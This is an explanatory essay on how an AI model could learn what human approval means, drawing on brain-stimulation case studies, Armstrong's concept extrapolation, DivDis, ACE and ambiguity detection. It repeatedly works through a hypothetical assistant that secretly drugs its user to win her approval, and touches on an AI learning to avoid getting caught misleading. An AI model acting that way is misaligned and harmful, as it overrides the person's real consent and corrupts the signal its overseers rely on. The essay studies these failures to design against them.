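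The larger pattern is hard to dismiss, though, because answers in Weijers's better-documented surveys also shifted from a large majority for reality to a small majority for the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Weijers's machine rejected a condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, so they weren't answering the question he meant to ask. Philosophers gave only slightly more consistent answers than other people when a researcher asked them about several versions.

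The machine replaces a person's whole world, whereas the tea changes only how Ana responds to her kitchen. Hindriks and Douven tested something closer to the tea, a pill that gives people pleasure without affecting what they perceive. They found that 53 per cent of people accepted the pill, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. Participants were choosing for themselves in advance, so this isn't evidence that they would forgive an assistant for secretly drugging them. It does suggest that many people have no fixed objection to feelings that come from a chemical.

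### Patients with a switch

Some patients treated with *deep brain stimulation* have had to decide whether to accept their own altered approvals. Surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current through part of the brain. Doctors can change the current or switch it off, and most of its effects on mood and thought then fade within hours, so the same person can judge the same choice with the current on and with it off.

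Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a man of 62 with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgery to implant a brain stimulator, he was admitted to hospital with mania that the stimulation had caused and a mood stabiliser did not relieve. He had grandiose ideas and serious debts, behaved chaotically and was not competent to make decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement came back, but his movement worsened so much that he was bedridden. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recall that the range of settings that controlled his movement without causing mania had narrowed as his disease progressed, and by then none was left.

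He could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-minded but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move about and look after himself. The doctors asked him while he was off stimulation, when they considered him competent, and he chose the ward. The hospital then legally committed him, as he had wished.

So a competent man can approve of becoming an altered approver. People can accept that decision without accepting every one he makes afterwards. If he had signed for another loan on the ward, few people would have counted the signature as his real approval, even though he had approved of the current that led to it.

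A German patient's request was harder to classify. Lone Frank tells his story in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, drawing on a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues. The 33-year-old had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After a battery change, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he found it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which brought both ratings roughly to normal.

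The next day he felt fine, but asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. Frank reports mostly medical and financial reasons: doctors need not exceed an established therapeutic level because a patient wants it, the benefits of permanent elation are unproven, and the treatment is expensive. The paper found nothing necessarily unethical in raising happiness this way. None of this implies that the man's wish wasn't his own. He made it at 3 volts, the setting both men had thought reasonable, but a day after feeling what 4 volts was like. Frank objects that everyone is an expert on their own mood, though few patients know how to regulate a heartbeat.

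Frank also describes an American woman who could control the current in an electrode implanted for chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it over two years, neglecting her husband, her children and her own hygiene, until she had an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Her family eventually pressed her to get help. Few people would take the fact that she kept choosing more current as proof that the treatment was going well. Her case is a real example of something close to Parfit's imagined addiction.

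Patients whose depression lifts are at the other extreme. When the neurologist Helen Mayberg and her surgical colleague first stimulated a small region of a depressed woman's brain in 2003, the woman compared the change to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling disappeared when they turned off the current. Mayberg says that she brings patients from minus 10 to 0 and leaves the rest to them. When a patient recovers and is glad of it, people usually consider the gladness her own, although some called the work a return to lobotomy when Mayberg published it.

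Many patients fall in between. Meier and D'Sa describe a hypothetical patient, Ruth, whose stimulator helps her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She also has bowel cancer, and she passes the capacity test whether the stimulator is on or off. With it on, she turns down a difficult operation that might prolong her life, because the risks and the recovery seem too much for her. With it off, she feels able to face them.

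Meier and D'Sa consider five ways for Ruth's doctors to decide which treatment she prefers, and find problems with all of them. The doctors could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, but that state may change after the operation. They could follow her latest choice, but it may come from a state she has hardly lived in. They could follow her earliest, but she may have made it before she had time to think. They could redesign the treatments until she chooses the same one in both states, but that may leave her without a real choice. They could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again. This is probably the most informative method, but she has to read the reasons with the stimulator either on or off, so she can't judge between the two states from a neutral one. Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one method for every case, since that would require settling what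 makes a preference authentic, and they note that a patient's authentic preference may sometimes be the one she has under stimulation.

### The woman who was happy with dementia

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her called her one of the happiest people he had known. She read mystery novels with the pages out of order, painted the same picture every day and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if, years earlier when her mind was clear, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia.

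Ronald Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy required others to follow the instructions she gave before she developed dementia. He distinguished people's *experiential interests* in enjoying what they do from their *critical interests* in living the kind of life they think is good. He argued that Margo can still enjoy her sandwiches but can no longer form a view about what makes her life as a whole a good one, so she has never replaced her earlier view and it still governs.

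Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, disagreed in a 1995 article. Many people take life as it comes rather than planning it as a coherent story. Those who sign such documents often know little about what life with dementia will be like, and Margo cannot reconsider hers in light of experience, as a competent patient could. Dresser's main concern was the patient as she is now, who enjoys her life and no longer cares about her earlier convictions. If illness has altered her mind so completely, it is also unclear why the woman who signed the document should have authority over her.

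Dresser's point about information seems to me the strongest argument against Dworkin, because it applies even to people who share his view of critical interests.

 

Lawmakers haven't settled the dispute either. In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors unless the patient has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this covers what she does after losing capacity. In the Netherlands in 2016, a doctor put a sedative in the coffee of a woman with advanced dementia before carrying out euthanasia, which she had requested in writing while still competent. She stirred during the procedure, and her relatives held her down. Prosecutors took the doctor to court, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a written request.

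### Sour grapes

What a person approves of can change without drugs or brain surgery. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster analysed *adaptive preferences*, in which a person stops wanting something because she cannot have it, without noticing why. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this process from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning through experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and learned that she prefers the country should still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. If her preference changes with what is available, it is probably adaptive.

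The contrast is clear in theory but hard to apply to real people. A woman whose family never let her study may say she doesn't want to, and she may have said so since childhood, so there is no earlier preference to compare with. Overruling her seems arrogant, but taking her at her word seems to reward whoever restricted her. Many disabled people object to being discounted in a similar way, when outsiders attribute their stated satisfaction with their lives to lowered expectations.

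### Four rules that fail

People who try to sort these cases usually use one of four rules: the earlier self decides, the later self decides, an approval counts only if reasons produced it, or an approval counts only if the person endorsed the process that produced it. The table applies these rules to five cases. Its last column is a judgement based on the law and medical practice above, since no survey has covered all five.

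| Approval | Earlier self agrees? | Later self agrees? | Reasons produced it? | Endorsed the process beforehand? | Does it count, for most people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The addict's morning wish for an injection | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ana's yes after the tea | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Ana's gladness after an antidepressant she had refused | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| The manic patient's signature on a loan | no | yes | no | yes | no |
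| A yes at gunpoint | no | no | yes | no | no |

Letting the earlier self decide gives the wrong answer about the antidepressant, because Ana refused it while she was depressed. Letting the later self decide would make the tea acceptable. Waiting until its drug wears off would fix that, but if the antidepressant wore off and Ana's depression returned, she might reject the treatment again. Requiring that the change come from reasons would exclude her recovery but allow the yes given at gunpoint, since a threat is a strong reason to say yes. Requiring endorsement beforehand would make the loan acceptable.

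No combination of the rules can match people's verdicts on both the tea and the antidepressant, because the rules give the same four answers for each and people judge them in opposite ways. Counting Ana's later endorsement of the process doesn't separate them either, because she endorses the tea too. People probably distinguish them because they believe that depression had impaired her judgement and the antidepressant restored it, whereas the tea impaired judgement that was working. This is Mayberg's distinction between bringing someone up to zero and going beyond it. It requires a standard of healthy judgement, and people don't have one precise enough to decide the cases of the German patient at 3 volts or Ruth.

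### What a learner could take from this

People agree on several of these cases well enough for a learner to take their verdict as given. They don't count a yes obtained by secretly drugging a healthy person, an addict's craving when she wishes, before and after, that she were not addicted, or a signature from someone too drunk or manic to weigh what he is signing. They do accept that a person's approval is just as much her own after relief from an illness that had distorted her judgement. The wider human record also settles the case of the drug in Ana's tea, which her 10,000 ratings leave open.

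People haven't settled other questions, including whether a life of artificial experiences is worse for the person living it, whether a patient may have more happiness than he medically needs, whether Margo's old document binds her doctors, and whether contentment with few options is real approval. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on well-being, describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but leave her more satisfied over her lifetime. An advanced assistant might one day be able to bring about such a change. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she prefers to honour the attachments she has now, and notes a likely reply, that people aren't always right about what is best for them.

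A learner trained on human answers to such cases could accurately estimate how opinion divides. If it instead gave a confident yes or no, that confidence would have to come from its inductive bias, the mix of people who supplied the answers, the wording of the question or some other source. The experience machine surveys show that wording alone can substantially change people's answers.

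## Concept extrapolation: carrying approval into the new case

A learner can answer some questions about altered approval from human records, but it will also meet cases that nobody has discussed. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI and a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks the learner should deliberately extend its concept of approval to those cases, as physicists extended the concept of energy when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics.

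Armstrong calls the underlying problem *model splintering*, in which features or concepts that work in one model of the world break down in the next. If a goal or reward depends on those features, the result is *reward splintering*. The remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which carries a concept over from the old model to the new one. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call this *value extrapolation* when the concept is a value, preference or goal, as approval is here.

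A concept can have more than one valid successor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of temperature. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, but the old idea survives in the study of how hot or cold people feel. A feverish patient may feel cold in a room that is warm by the thermometer, and both the feeling and the reading can be correct.

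### How one feature becomes two

In Armstrong's formalism, a model is a triple M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution over some feature values given others, as the gas laws give the temperature once the pressure and volume are known.

A *refinement* M* = {F*, E*, Q*} covers every environment in the old model and is better in some way, such as accuracy. A map q takes new environments to the old ones they refine, usually by dropping the added features. Given a reward R in the old model, a *refactoring* is any reward R* in the new model that matches R on the old cases, meaning that R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every environment e* where q is defined.

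The model behind Ana's 10,000 ratings has one feature for approval, and R is 1 when she approves and 0 when she doesn't. A refined model has two features, whether she says yes (S) and whether she would think well of the action if nothing had interfered with her brain (J). Apart from slips of the finger, S and J had the same value in every rating, so each is a refactoring of R. So is any mixture αS + (1 − α)J, because it equals 1 when both features are 1 and 0 when both are 0. The refactorings give different values once the assistant drugs Ana's tea and cancels another dinner with her sister.

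| Action | Says yes (S) | Judges well of it (J) | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders the coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancels dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels dinner after drugging the tea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A silly refactoring such as "says yes, except on the third of March next year" also fits every rating, just as "grue" fits every emerald. Armstrong therefore counts a refactoring as *natural* only if it roughly matches the old reward on the old cases and has a simple definition in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters the reward if it leaves no natural refactoring, or several that differ noticeably. He admits that "simple" and "roughly" are loose terms, and suggests treating splintering as a matter of degree.

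Adding a feature does not always splinter the reward. If Q* gives zero probability to every environment in which S and J differ, the refactorings all agree in the environments that can occur under Q*. Ana's reward splinters once the assistant can obtain the drug. Armstrong's essay *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends extra caution about separations like this, which an AI's own choices can cause.

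The order in which a learner adds features also matters. Suppose it extends the reward to a wider world while it can detect only S. The only natural extension is then S. If the learner later learns to detect J, the reward is already S everywhere, including after the tea, so nothing appears to splinter. The learner has to go back to the original ratings to find that J would have fitted them equally well. Armstrong advises comparing each new model with the original ratings, not just with the model before it.

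S and J each cover two readings of approval. S covers the report and brain-state readings, which differ when an electrode moves Ana's finger. J covers the earlier-self and reflective readings, which differ when she refuses an antidepressant but is later glad she was given it. An AI that has dealt with the tea case would have to extrapolate again for each of these.

The essay has an example close to Ana's case. An AI talks to people who then click either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction", and the clicks set its reward. Later it starts tracking smiles, which almost always accompany a happy click. The reward splinters only when the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. The essay adds that a more general feature, such as human approval, can sometimes reunite the splintered features. That might help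 an AI choose between smiles and clicks, but it doesn't help with Ana, because her approval is itself what has splintered.

Splitting a value also has a drawback that splitting a purely descriptive concept doesn't. If designers decide that people who can't form new memories do not have "true" happiness, an AI that promotes true happiness may sacrifice the happiness those people do have. Similarly, an AI following a rule to ignore whatever Ana says under a drug would also ignore her when she says no, which would matter if the drug were a hospital sedative.

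Koen Holtman, who also works on AI safety, objected that Armstrong had merged two problems, going out of distribution and splintering. Suppose engineers train a classifier on black cats and white dogs, then show it a white cat. The classifier is now out of distribution, but its features and probabilities haven't changed. He suggested that splintering happens when a learning system revises its own model. Engineers can guard against the first problem by controlling what the classifier sees, and against the second by restricting how it revises itself. Armstrong replied that lessons from one problem may apply to the other, and Holtman agreed that the options are much the same once either has happened.

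Holtman prevents splintering by defining the reward using only sensor readings and commands to the machine's moving parts, which keep their meaning however the rest of the model changes. For Ana's assistant, the obvious sensor is the button. The reward would then never splinter, but her drugged yes would count as approval, because this design builds in the report reading.

### Training rules to disagree

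Armstrong's formalism doesn't include a way for a neural network to find the rival refactorings. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method called DivDis that does something close to this for classifiers. In their running example, a set of photographs shows every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal fits the labels, and so does one based on the background. Ordinary training returns only one rule, usually the one based on the most conspicuous feature.

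DivDis needs labelled examples and a second collection of unlabelled ones from the new setting, such as photographs that include cows in the desert. It trains one network with several outputs, or heads, which share most of their machinery. Training adjusts the heads to reduce the sum of three penalties:

- errors on the labelled examples, for each head;
- the information that each pair of heads shares about the unlabelled examples;
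- optionally, any departure from the expected proportion of each label, which stops a head from calling every new photograph a cow.

The second penalty uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's answer helps to predict another's. Suppose Ana's engineers had unlabelled recordings in which the four combinations of S and J were equally common. A head that followed S and a head that followed J would share 0 bits, while two heads that followed S would share 1 bit. A head that followed S and another that always gave the opposite answer would also share 1 bit, although they would disagree about every recording. An inverted head still relies on the same feature, so Lee and colleagues penalise shared information rather than simply rewarding disagreement.

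To choose between the heads, DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which they disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In the running example, one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on data where a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly, and it did better with 4 new labels than two methods that retrain a network did with 128.

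Ana's difficulty is that the unlabelled collection has to contain altered approvers, and her engineers can't reasonably drug people to obtain recordings. The collection also determines which rules the method can find. Armstrong explains this on AXRP with pictures of one handwritten digit above another. During training the two digits always match, so people see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the pictures. The useful split is between top and bottom if the unlabelled pictures contain a 0 above a 1, and between left and right if they contain digits made of mismatched halves. Similarly, recordings of drugged tea would separate S from J but not the earlier-self reading from the reflective one, because the tea gets the same label under both.

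### Captions and faces

Armstrong's company built a test for methods of this kind and used it as a toy model of *wireheading*, which means getting a signal of success by manipulating the signal or its source instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the test images, each of which shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled set, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling ones "SAD". The unlabelled set also includes faces with the wrong word. If an AI were rewarded for images labelled happy and learned to change the writing, it could put "HAPPY" on unsmiling faces.

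The labels don't show whether the trainers wanted a classifier that reads faces or one that reads text, so a method has to produce both. The method's score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a set in which all four combinations of face and word are equally common. A method that behaves mostly at random can score 0.75. When 10 per cent of the unlabelled images were mismatches, Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925. DivDis tends to work best when about half are mismatches. This may be because it penalises heads for sharing information. If S and J differed in only 10 per cent of Ana's recordings, equally often in each direction, the two correct heads would still share about 0.53 bits.

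Holtman thought the test was more about grouping than unfamiliar cases. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters, identify the two that also appear in the labelled set, and pair them with the other two in both possible ways. Another reader asked what would stop someone from cropping each image to leave only the face or only the word. The reply was that this would be cheating because it uses a person's knowledge of which features matter. Holtman agreed for a benchmark, but said that if he were buying a safety product, he would want it to contain as much of that knowledge as possible. A reply on the company's behalf described the images as a toy model of a tool for engineers who already know their product and want help when its features splinter. Holtman accepted that description.

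The captioned faces model only some kinds of altered approval. The word "HAPPY" on an unsmiling face resembles the electrode that presses the button while Ana feels nothing. But the drug in her tea produces the yes, the feeling and probably the smile as well. An image of her afterwards would show a smiling face marked "HAPPY", just like the labelled examples, and both classifiers would call it happy. To tell the drugged tea from the coffee, a method would need another feature for what caused the smile, and unlabelled examples in which the cause varied.

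### The coin again

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the video game in which agents had learned to run right and ignore the coin. Its algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), starts with an agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, moving mostly right and recording what it sees in the first 50 time-steps of each. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

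An agent can then pursue the average of the two candidates, or a person can choose between them. The person looks at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and picks the right one, which supplies a single bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time-steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the standard and final agents on 50,000 levels each.

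| Agent | Reached the coin | Gain over baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper calls the last result a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent, but that figure compares only the two agents' gains over the baseline. The final ACE agent reached the coin about 1.2 times as often as the standard one and still missed it in 28 per cent of levels. Part of its gain may also come from practice in the new kind of level, which the standard agent did not have. Its behaviour is better evidence than its score. In one level both agents jumped past the coin, and the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

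Nobody outside the company can check how ACE produces its two candidates, because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper doesn't describe its steps. According to Fortune (2023), Armstrong said that he saw good progress with half as many exploratory examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none. No independent replication appears to have been published. The maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the same kind of failure by a different method, so they don't confirm ACE's results.

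In an independent study of the game, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a standard agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, a method such as ACE could not extrapolate from the agent's own features and would have to find the coin in the raw images. A reward model trained on Ana's ratings might similarly have no feature for what caused her approval, because the cause never helped it to predict a label.

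Pursuing both candidates also works less well for Ana than for the coin. With an equal mixture of S and J, cancelling her dinner scores 0 if she is sober and 0.5 if she is drugged, so drugging her still improves the score. Taking the lower of the two values gives 0 either way. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests starting with a smooth approximation to this minimum, because human values are easy to damage. The drawback is that a low value on any one candidate keeps the score low, however high the others are. If the earlier-self reading is among the candidates, Ana's gladness about the antidepressant doesn't raise the score either.

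### Is the intended meaning next in line?

Asking a human to choose between two candidates is useful only if one of them is right, and Armstrong argues that one often will be. On AXRP, he imagines an AI trained on videos of happy people, which earn more reward than videos of sad people. The wireheaded hypothesis, that the reward is for the videos themselves, always fits best. But an AI with a good model of the world also knows that people exist outside the videos and are sometimes happy and sometimes sad. He believes that "make those people happy" ranks not far below the wireheaded hypothesis, and well above any hypothesis about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can rule out wireheading, the next candidate should be roughly what they meant. He calls this a strong belief but says he has "not proven this result."

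Ruling out one unwanted reading can leave the learner favouring another, as with the invented learner in the earlier calculation. Ruling out the report reading, the most likely at the start, raises the brain-state reading to about 89 per cent, but the tea still counts under that reading. Ruling out the brain-state reading as well leaves about 97 per cent on the earlier-self reading, under which the antidepressant does not count. An engineer who wanted the reflective reading would have to reject all three to reach it. Armstrong's argument is about distinguishing people from videos of people, whereas a drugged Ana is a real person.

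Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI with brain-like learning might get its motives, doubts the general assumption too. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he compares the rule "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so he sees no reason to expect the good rule to be simpler. He is fairly sure an AI would learn the bad one first, because it connects directly with people's visible annoyance.

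### Value generalisation

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2026 with a research programme on what he now calls *value generalisation*, which he divides into three steps. First, an AI has to notice when a situation doesn't fit its concepts in a way that matters to its values. Then it has to pick the features that are relevant to a decision. Finally, it weighs those features, reaches a verdict and repeats the process, with outside criticism where possible. In Ana's kitchen, the AI would have to notice that her sudden enthusiasm for everything is odd, identify the drug as relevant rather than the brand of tea, and weigh how her approval arose against her obvious pleasure.

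He thinks language models are already good at weighing features, but only when somebody has given them the right ones. He tried to show this by asking one a trick question. An accurate description can still leave out what matters. For example, "Ana has had no complaints about her assistant since it changed the way it makes tea" is true, and it would probably lead to a favourable verdict.

Armstrong also says the skill must be *explicit*, meaning that designers can build its results into the AI's goals. As Hibbard's critics argued, it is not enough for the AI to know what Ana would want. Approval is also harder to extend than a scientific concept. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force once it stopped being useful, but an AI that is supposed to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering for the same reason.

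One reader of his work on CoinRun argued that any AI powerful enough to be dangerous should handle splintering on its own, since an AI able to do science must notice when two hypotheses fit its data and devise a test to separate them. This is plausible for the coin, since the AI can try both goals or ask. But while an experiment can settle whether there is an ether, if the AI gave Ana the drug and asked her opinion, she would just say yes again.

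Armstrong himself considers this research dangerous. To learn how smiling relates to happiness, an AI must learn how smiles go together with hormones, brain activity and what people say, and which of these it could change separately. The same procedure would help it pursue any other goal in an unfamiliar situation. He therefore expects progress on values to make AI systems more capable, with little benefit in the other direction. He would rather do the work soon, while the systems that gain this skill are weaker and easier to control.

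He also proposes doing it in a company, which could keep dangerous results private and put an independent ethics board in charge of the intellectual property. That may limit misuse, but it also keeps critics from finding mistakes. Armstrong has withheld some of his plans. So far he has published arguments and a plan of work, but no results from the new programme. He says the best way to judge the idea is to try it and see whether it succeeds quickly or breaks up into unrelated problems.

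### A concept that keeps learning

Ana's assistant would presumably keep learning every day, whereas the discussion so far treats extrapolation as a single step from a concept to a verdict. Byrnes has long had trouble applying Armstrong's account to a system that keeps learning. Commenting on *Reward splintering for AI design*, he wrote that he expects features to apply in degrees. A new event might match a desirable feature at 84 per cent and an undesirable one at 52 per cent, even though neither the learner's model nor its surroundings had changed. One feature never visibly becomes two, so the system gets no signal to start extrapolating. Byrnes suggests giving extra weight to bad matches. If they count double, the event scores 84 − 104 = −20, and the system avoids it. The tea might be such an event, matching "Ana approves" strongly and "someone has tampered with Ana" more weakly.

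Byrnes later tried to work out a complete account of an agent of this kind but couldn't make it coherent. He sent a draft to Armstrong, who replied that he had a great answer but could not make it public.

His 2025 essay presents the difficulty as a dilemma. It considers an AI with two learning processes, one that improves its model of the world and one that adjusts its desires to match the reward it receives. If the second process keeps running, the AI's desires fit the reward more and more closely, including its flaws. When the reward depends on human signals of happiness, one flaw is that the AI can get more reward by modifying the humans. Designers could switch the second process off, but the AI would then have to apply a fixed set of desires to a world they never saw.

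The invented learner illustrates the first danger. After the engineers' single "no" label, the probability that drugged approval counts was about 28 per cent. Suppose that the assistant then drugs Ana, she presses yes to having been drugged, and the learner treats this as one more label. Because the learner learns from Ana's answers, as its designers intended, drugging her changes its concept of approval. Her yes cancels the "no" and returns the probability to its original 97.5 per cent. A second drugged yes raises it to 99.97 per cent.

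If the engineers freeze the learner before anyone touches the tea, the drug cannot do this. But the learner then permanently keeps its 28 per cent and any wrong assumptions about antidepressants and treatments invented later. Franklin and colleagues call continual learning essential for concept extrapolation, which seems to rule out freezing everything. ACE suggests a compromise, in which the system keeps learning from unlabelled cases but accepts new labels only at a few guarded moments. The drug could still corrupt a label if Ana were asked at one of those moments, but a few answers are easier to guard than thousands.

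Byrnes describes something similar in people. He thinks the brain learns compassion when other people are physically present, using crude inborn detectors for faces and voices, and largely stops adjusting it when they are absent. People can therefore care about distant strangers without gradually learning that harming them has no downside. Ana's engineers could copy this by letting her ratings change the concept only when a simple test shows that she is sober. A blood test might catch the drug in the tea, but it would miss the electrode. A test broad enough to catch every alteration would need a standard for which changes to a brain count as tampering, which is most of what the engineers hoped the concept would learn.

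Freezing may also look safer than it is. According to Byrnes, people find it easy to extend a phrase such as "human flourishing" to strange cases because they are really asking themselves whether each case seems good. An AI that has learned the phrase as a bundle of associations lacks those reactions and could extend it in ways that people would find absurd. One commenter replied that language models already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases by drawing on what they have absorbed from human culture. Byrnes had already partly answered this by noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so many cases that sound outlandish are familiar to a language model. Happiness drugs and pleasure electrodes are among the most familiar, so a good verdict on them would be weak evidence about alterations that nobody has yet imagined.

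## Detecting that a case is ambiguous

Before a learner can extend its concept of approval to a new case, or ask someone else to, something must detect that the existing concept doesn't settle the case. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treated this as a separate research problem, which they called *inductive ambiguity identification*. The aim is to build a system that detects cases whose classification is highly underdetermined by the training data and reports them to its operators.

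In one version of the tank story, the Soviet tanks are all in sunshine and the American ones all under cloud. The goal is for the network to recognise that it has no example of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and to ask, without having to guess that its trainers care about tanks rather than weather. Ana's assistant would only have to notice that the four readings of approval give different answers about the drug in her tea, without knowing which reading she meant. The essay *Inductive ambiguity* suggests that a person in that position might ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?"

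### Noise, doubt and novelty

Noise alone doesn't make a case ambiguous in this sense. Suppose Ana accepts a second cup of coffee on about half of all afternoons, with no pattern. The learner can't predict her answer, but the case isn't ambiguous, because the four readings don't differ on it.

A case can also be ambiguous when the learner is confident about it. The invented learner started out 97.5 per cent sure that drugged approval counts. If the engineers told it to ask whenever its confidence fell below 95 per cent, it would never ask about the tea.

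Many new things are not ambiguous. An order from a shop that opened yesterday is new, but the verdict on it will be the same under all four readings. The tea, by contrast, may hardly look new, because the assistant has made tea hundreds of times and a few drops of clear liquid barely change how it looks.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two popular families of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One measures how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to give. The other measures how far the classifier's internal features for an input lie from those it produced in training. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may misclassify an aeroplane with complete confidence if the aeroplane has the features the classifier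 uses to tell cats from dogs.

### Knows what it knows

A more direct test of ambiguity is whether the rules that fit the data give different answers for the case. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a theory of learning, usually called KWIK, on this idea. In one example, a traveller repeatedly chooses between routes without knowing what every road costs. If she fills in plausible guesses for the roads she hasn't tried, she may settle on a route that costs 13 and never find the one that costs 12. If she keeps track of which costs she can work out from experience, she will know that one road's cost is still unknown and try it.

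A KWIK learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is correct. An opponent may choose which one, and may also choose the cases and their order. For each case the learner either gives an answer, which has to be right, or outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct label. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The number of "I don't know"s has to stay below a limit that depends on the set of rules. (In the general version, answers need only be accurate to within some margin, and the learner may fail with some small probability.)

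When the set is finite and the labels are reliable, a simple procedure meets these demands:

1. Keep every rule that agrees with all the labels so far.
2. For each new case, work out what each remaining rule predicts.
3. If the predictions are all the same, give that answer.
4. If they differ, output "I don't know", receive the label and delete every rule that predicted something else.

Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one wrong rule and never the correct one, so a learner that starts with |H| rules can say it at most |H| − 1 times. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one regular starts fights unless another, a peacemaker, is also there. Ten regulars make 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 labels to predict every evening. Learning each possible crowd separately could take 1,024 labels.

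With Ana's four readings, the procedure can answer "I don't know" at most three times. The table shows how it handles four cases, assuming the correct label is "no" for the tea and "yes" for the antidepressant. Whose answer should count as correct is a separate question.

| Case | Report | Brain-state | Earlier-self | Reflective | Output | Label received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee reordered | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
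| Drug in the tea | yes | yes | no | no | I don't know | no |
| Electrode that moves her finger | deleted | deleted | no | no | no | |
| Antidepressant refused while ill, welcomed afterwards | deleted | deleted | no | yes | I don't know | yes |

After two queries, only the reflective reading remains. The learner doesn't need to ask about the electrode, because both readings left after the tea query rule it out. If the learner had asked about the electrode first, a "no" would have eliminated only the report reading. Asking about the tea would then have eliminated only the brain-state reading, and the learner would have needed all three queries.

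The starting probabilities don't affect whether this learner asks a question. The reflective reading, at 0.08 per cent, can trigger one just as well as the report reading, at 78 per cent, which is why this learner flags the tea case and the confidence threshold doesn't. But the learner treats every label as certain, so if Ana accidentally gives the wrong answer about the tea, it permanently deletes the right reading. Li, Littman and Walsh have procedures for noisy labels, but these procedures need more labels. To estimate how often someone would say yes, to within 10 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence, their bound is 185 observations of the same case.

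### A committee of networks

Nobody can list the rules that a large neural network might learn, and Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient KWIK procedures exist only for simple sets of rules. Engineers usually use an *ensemble* instead. They train several networks on the same ratings with different random seeds, and flag any case where the networks' predictions differ.

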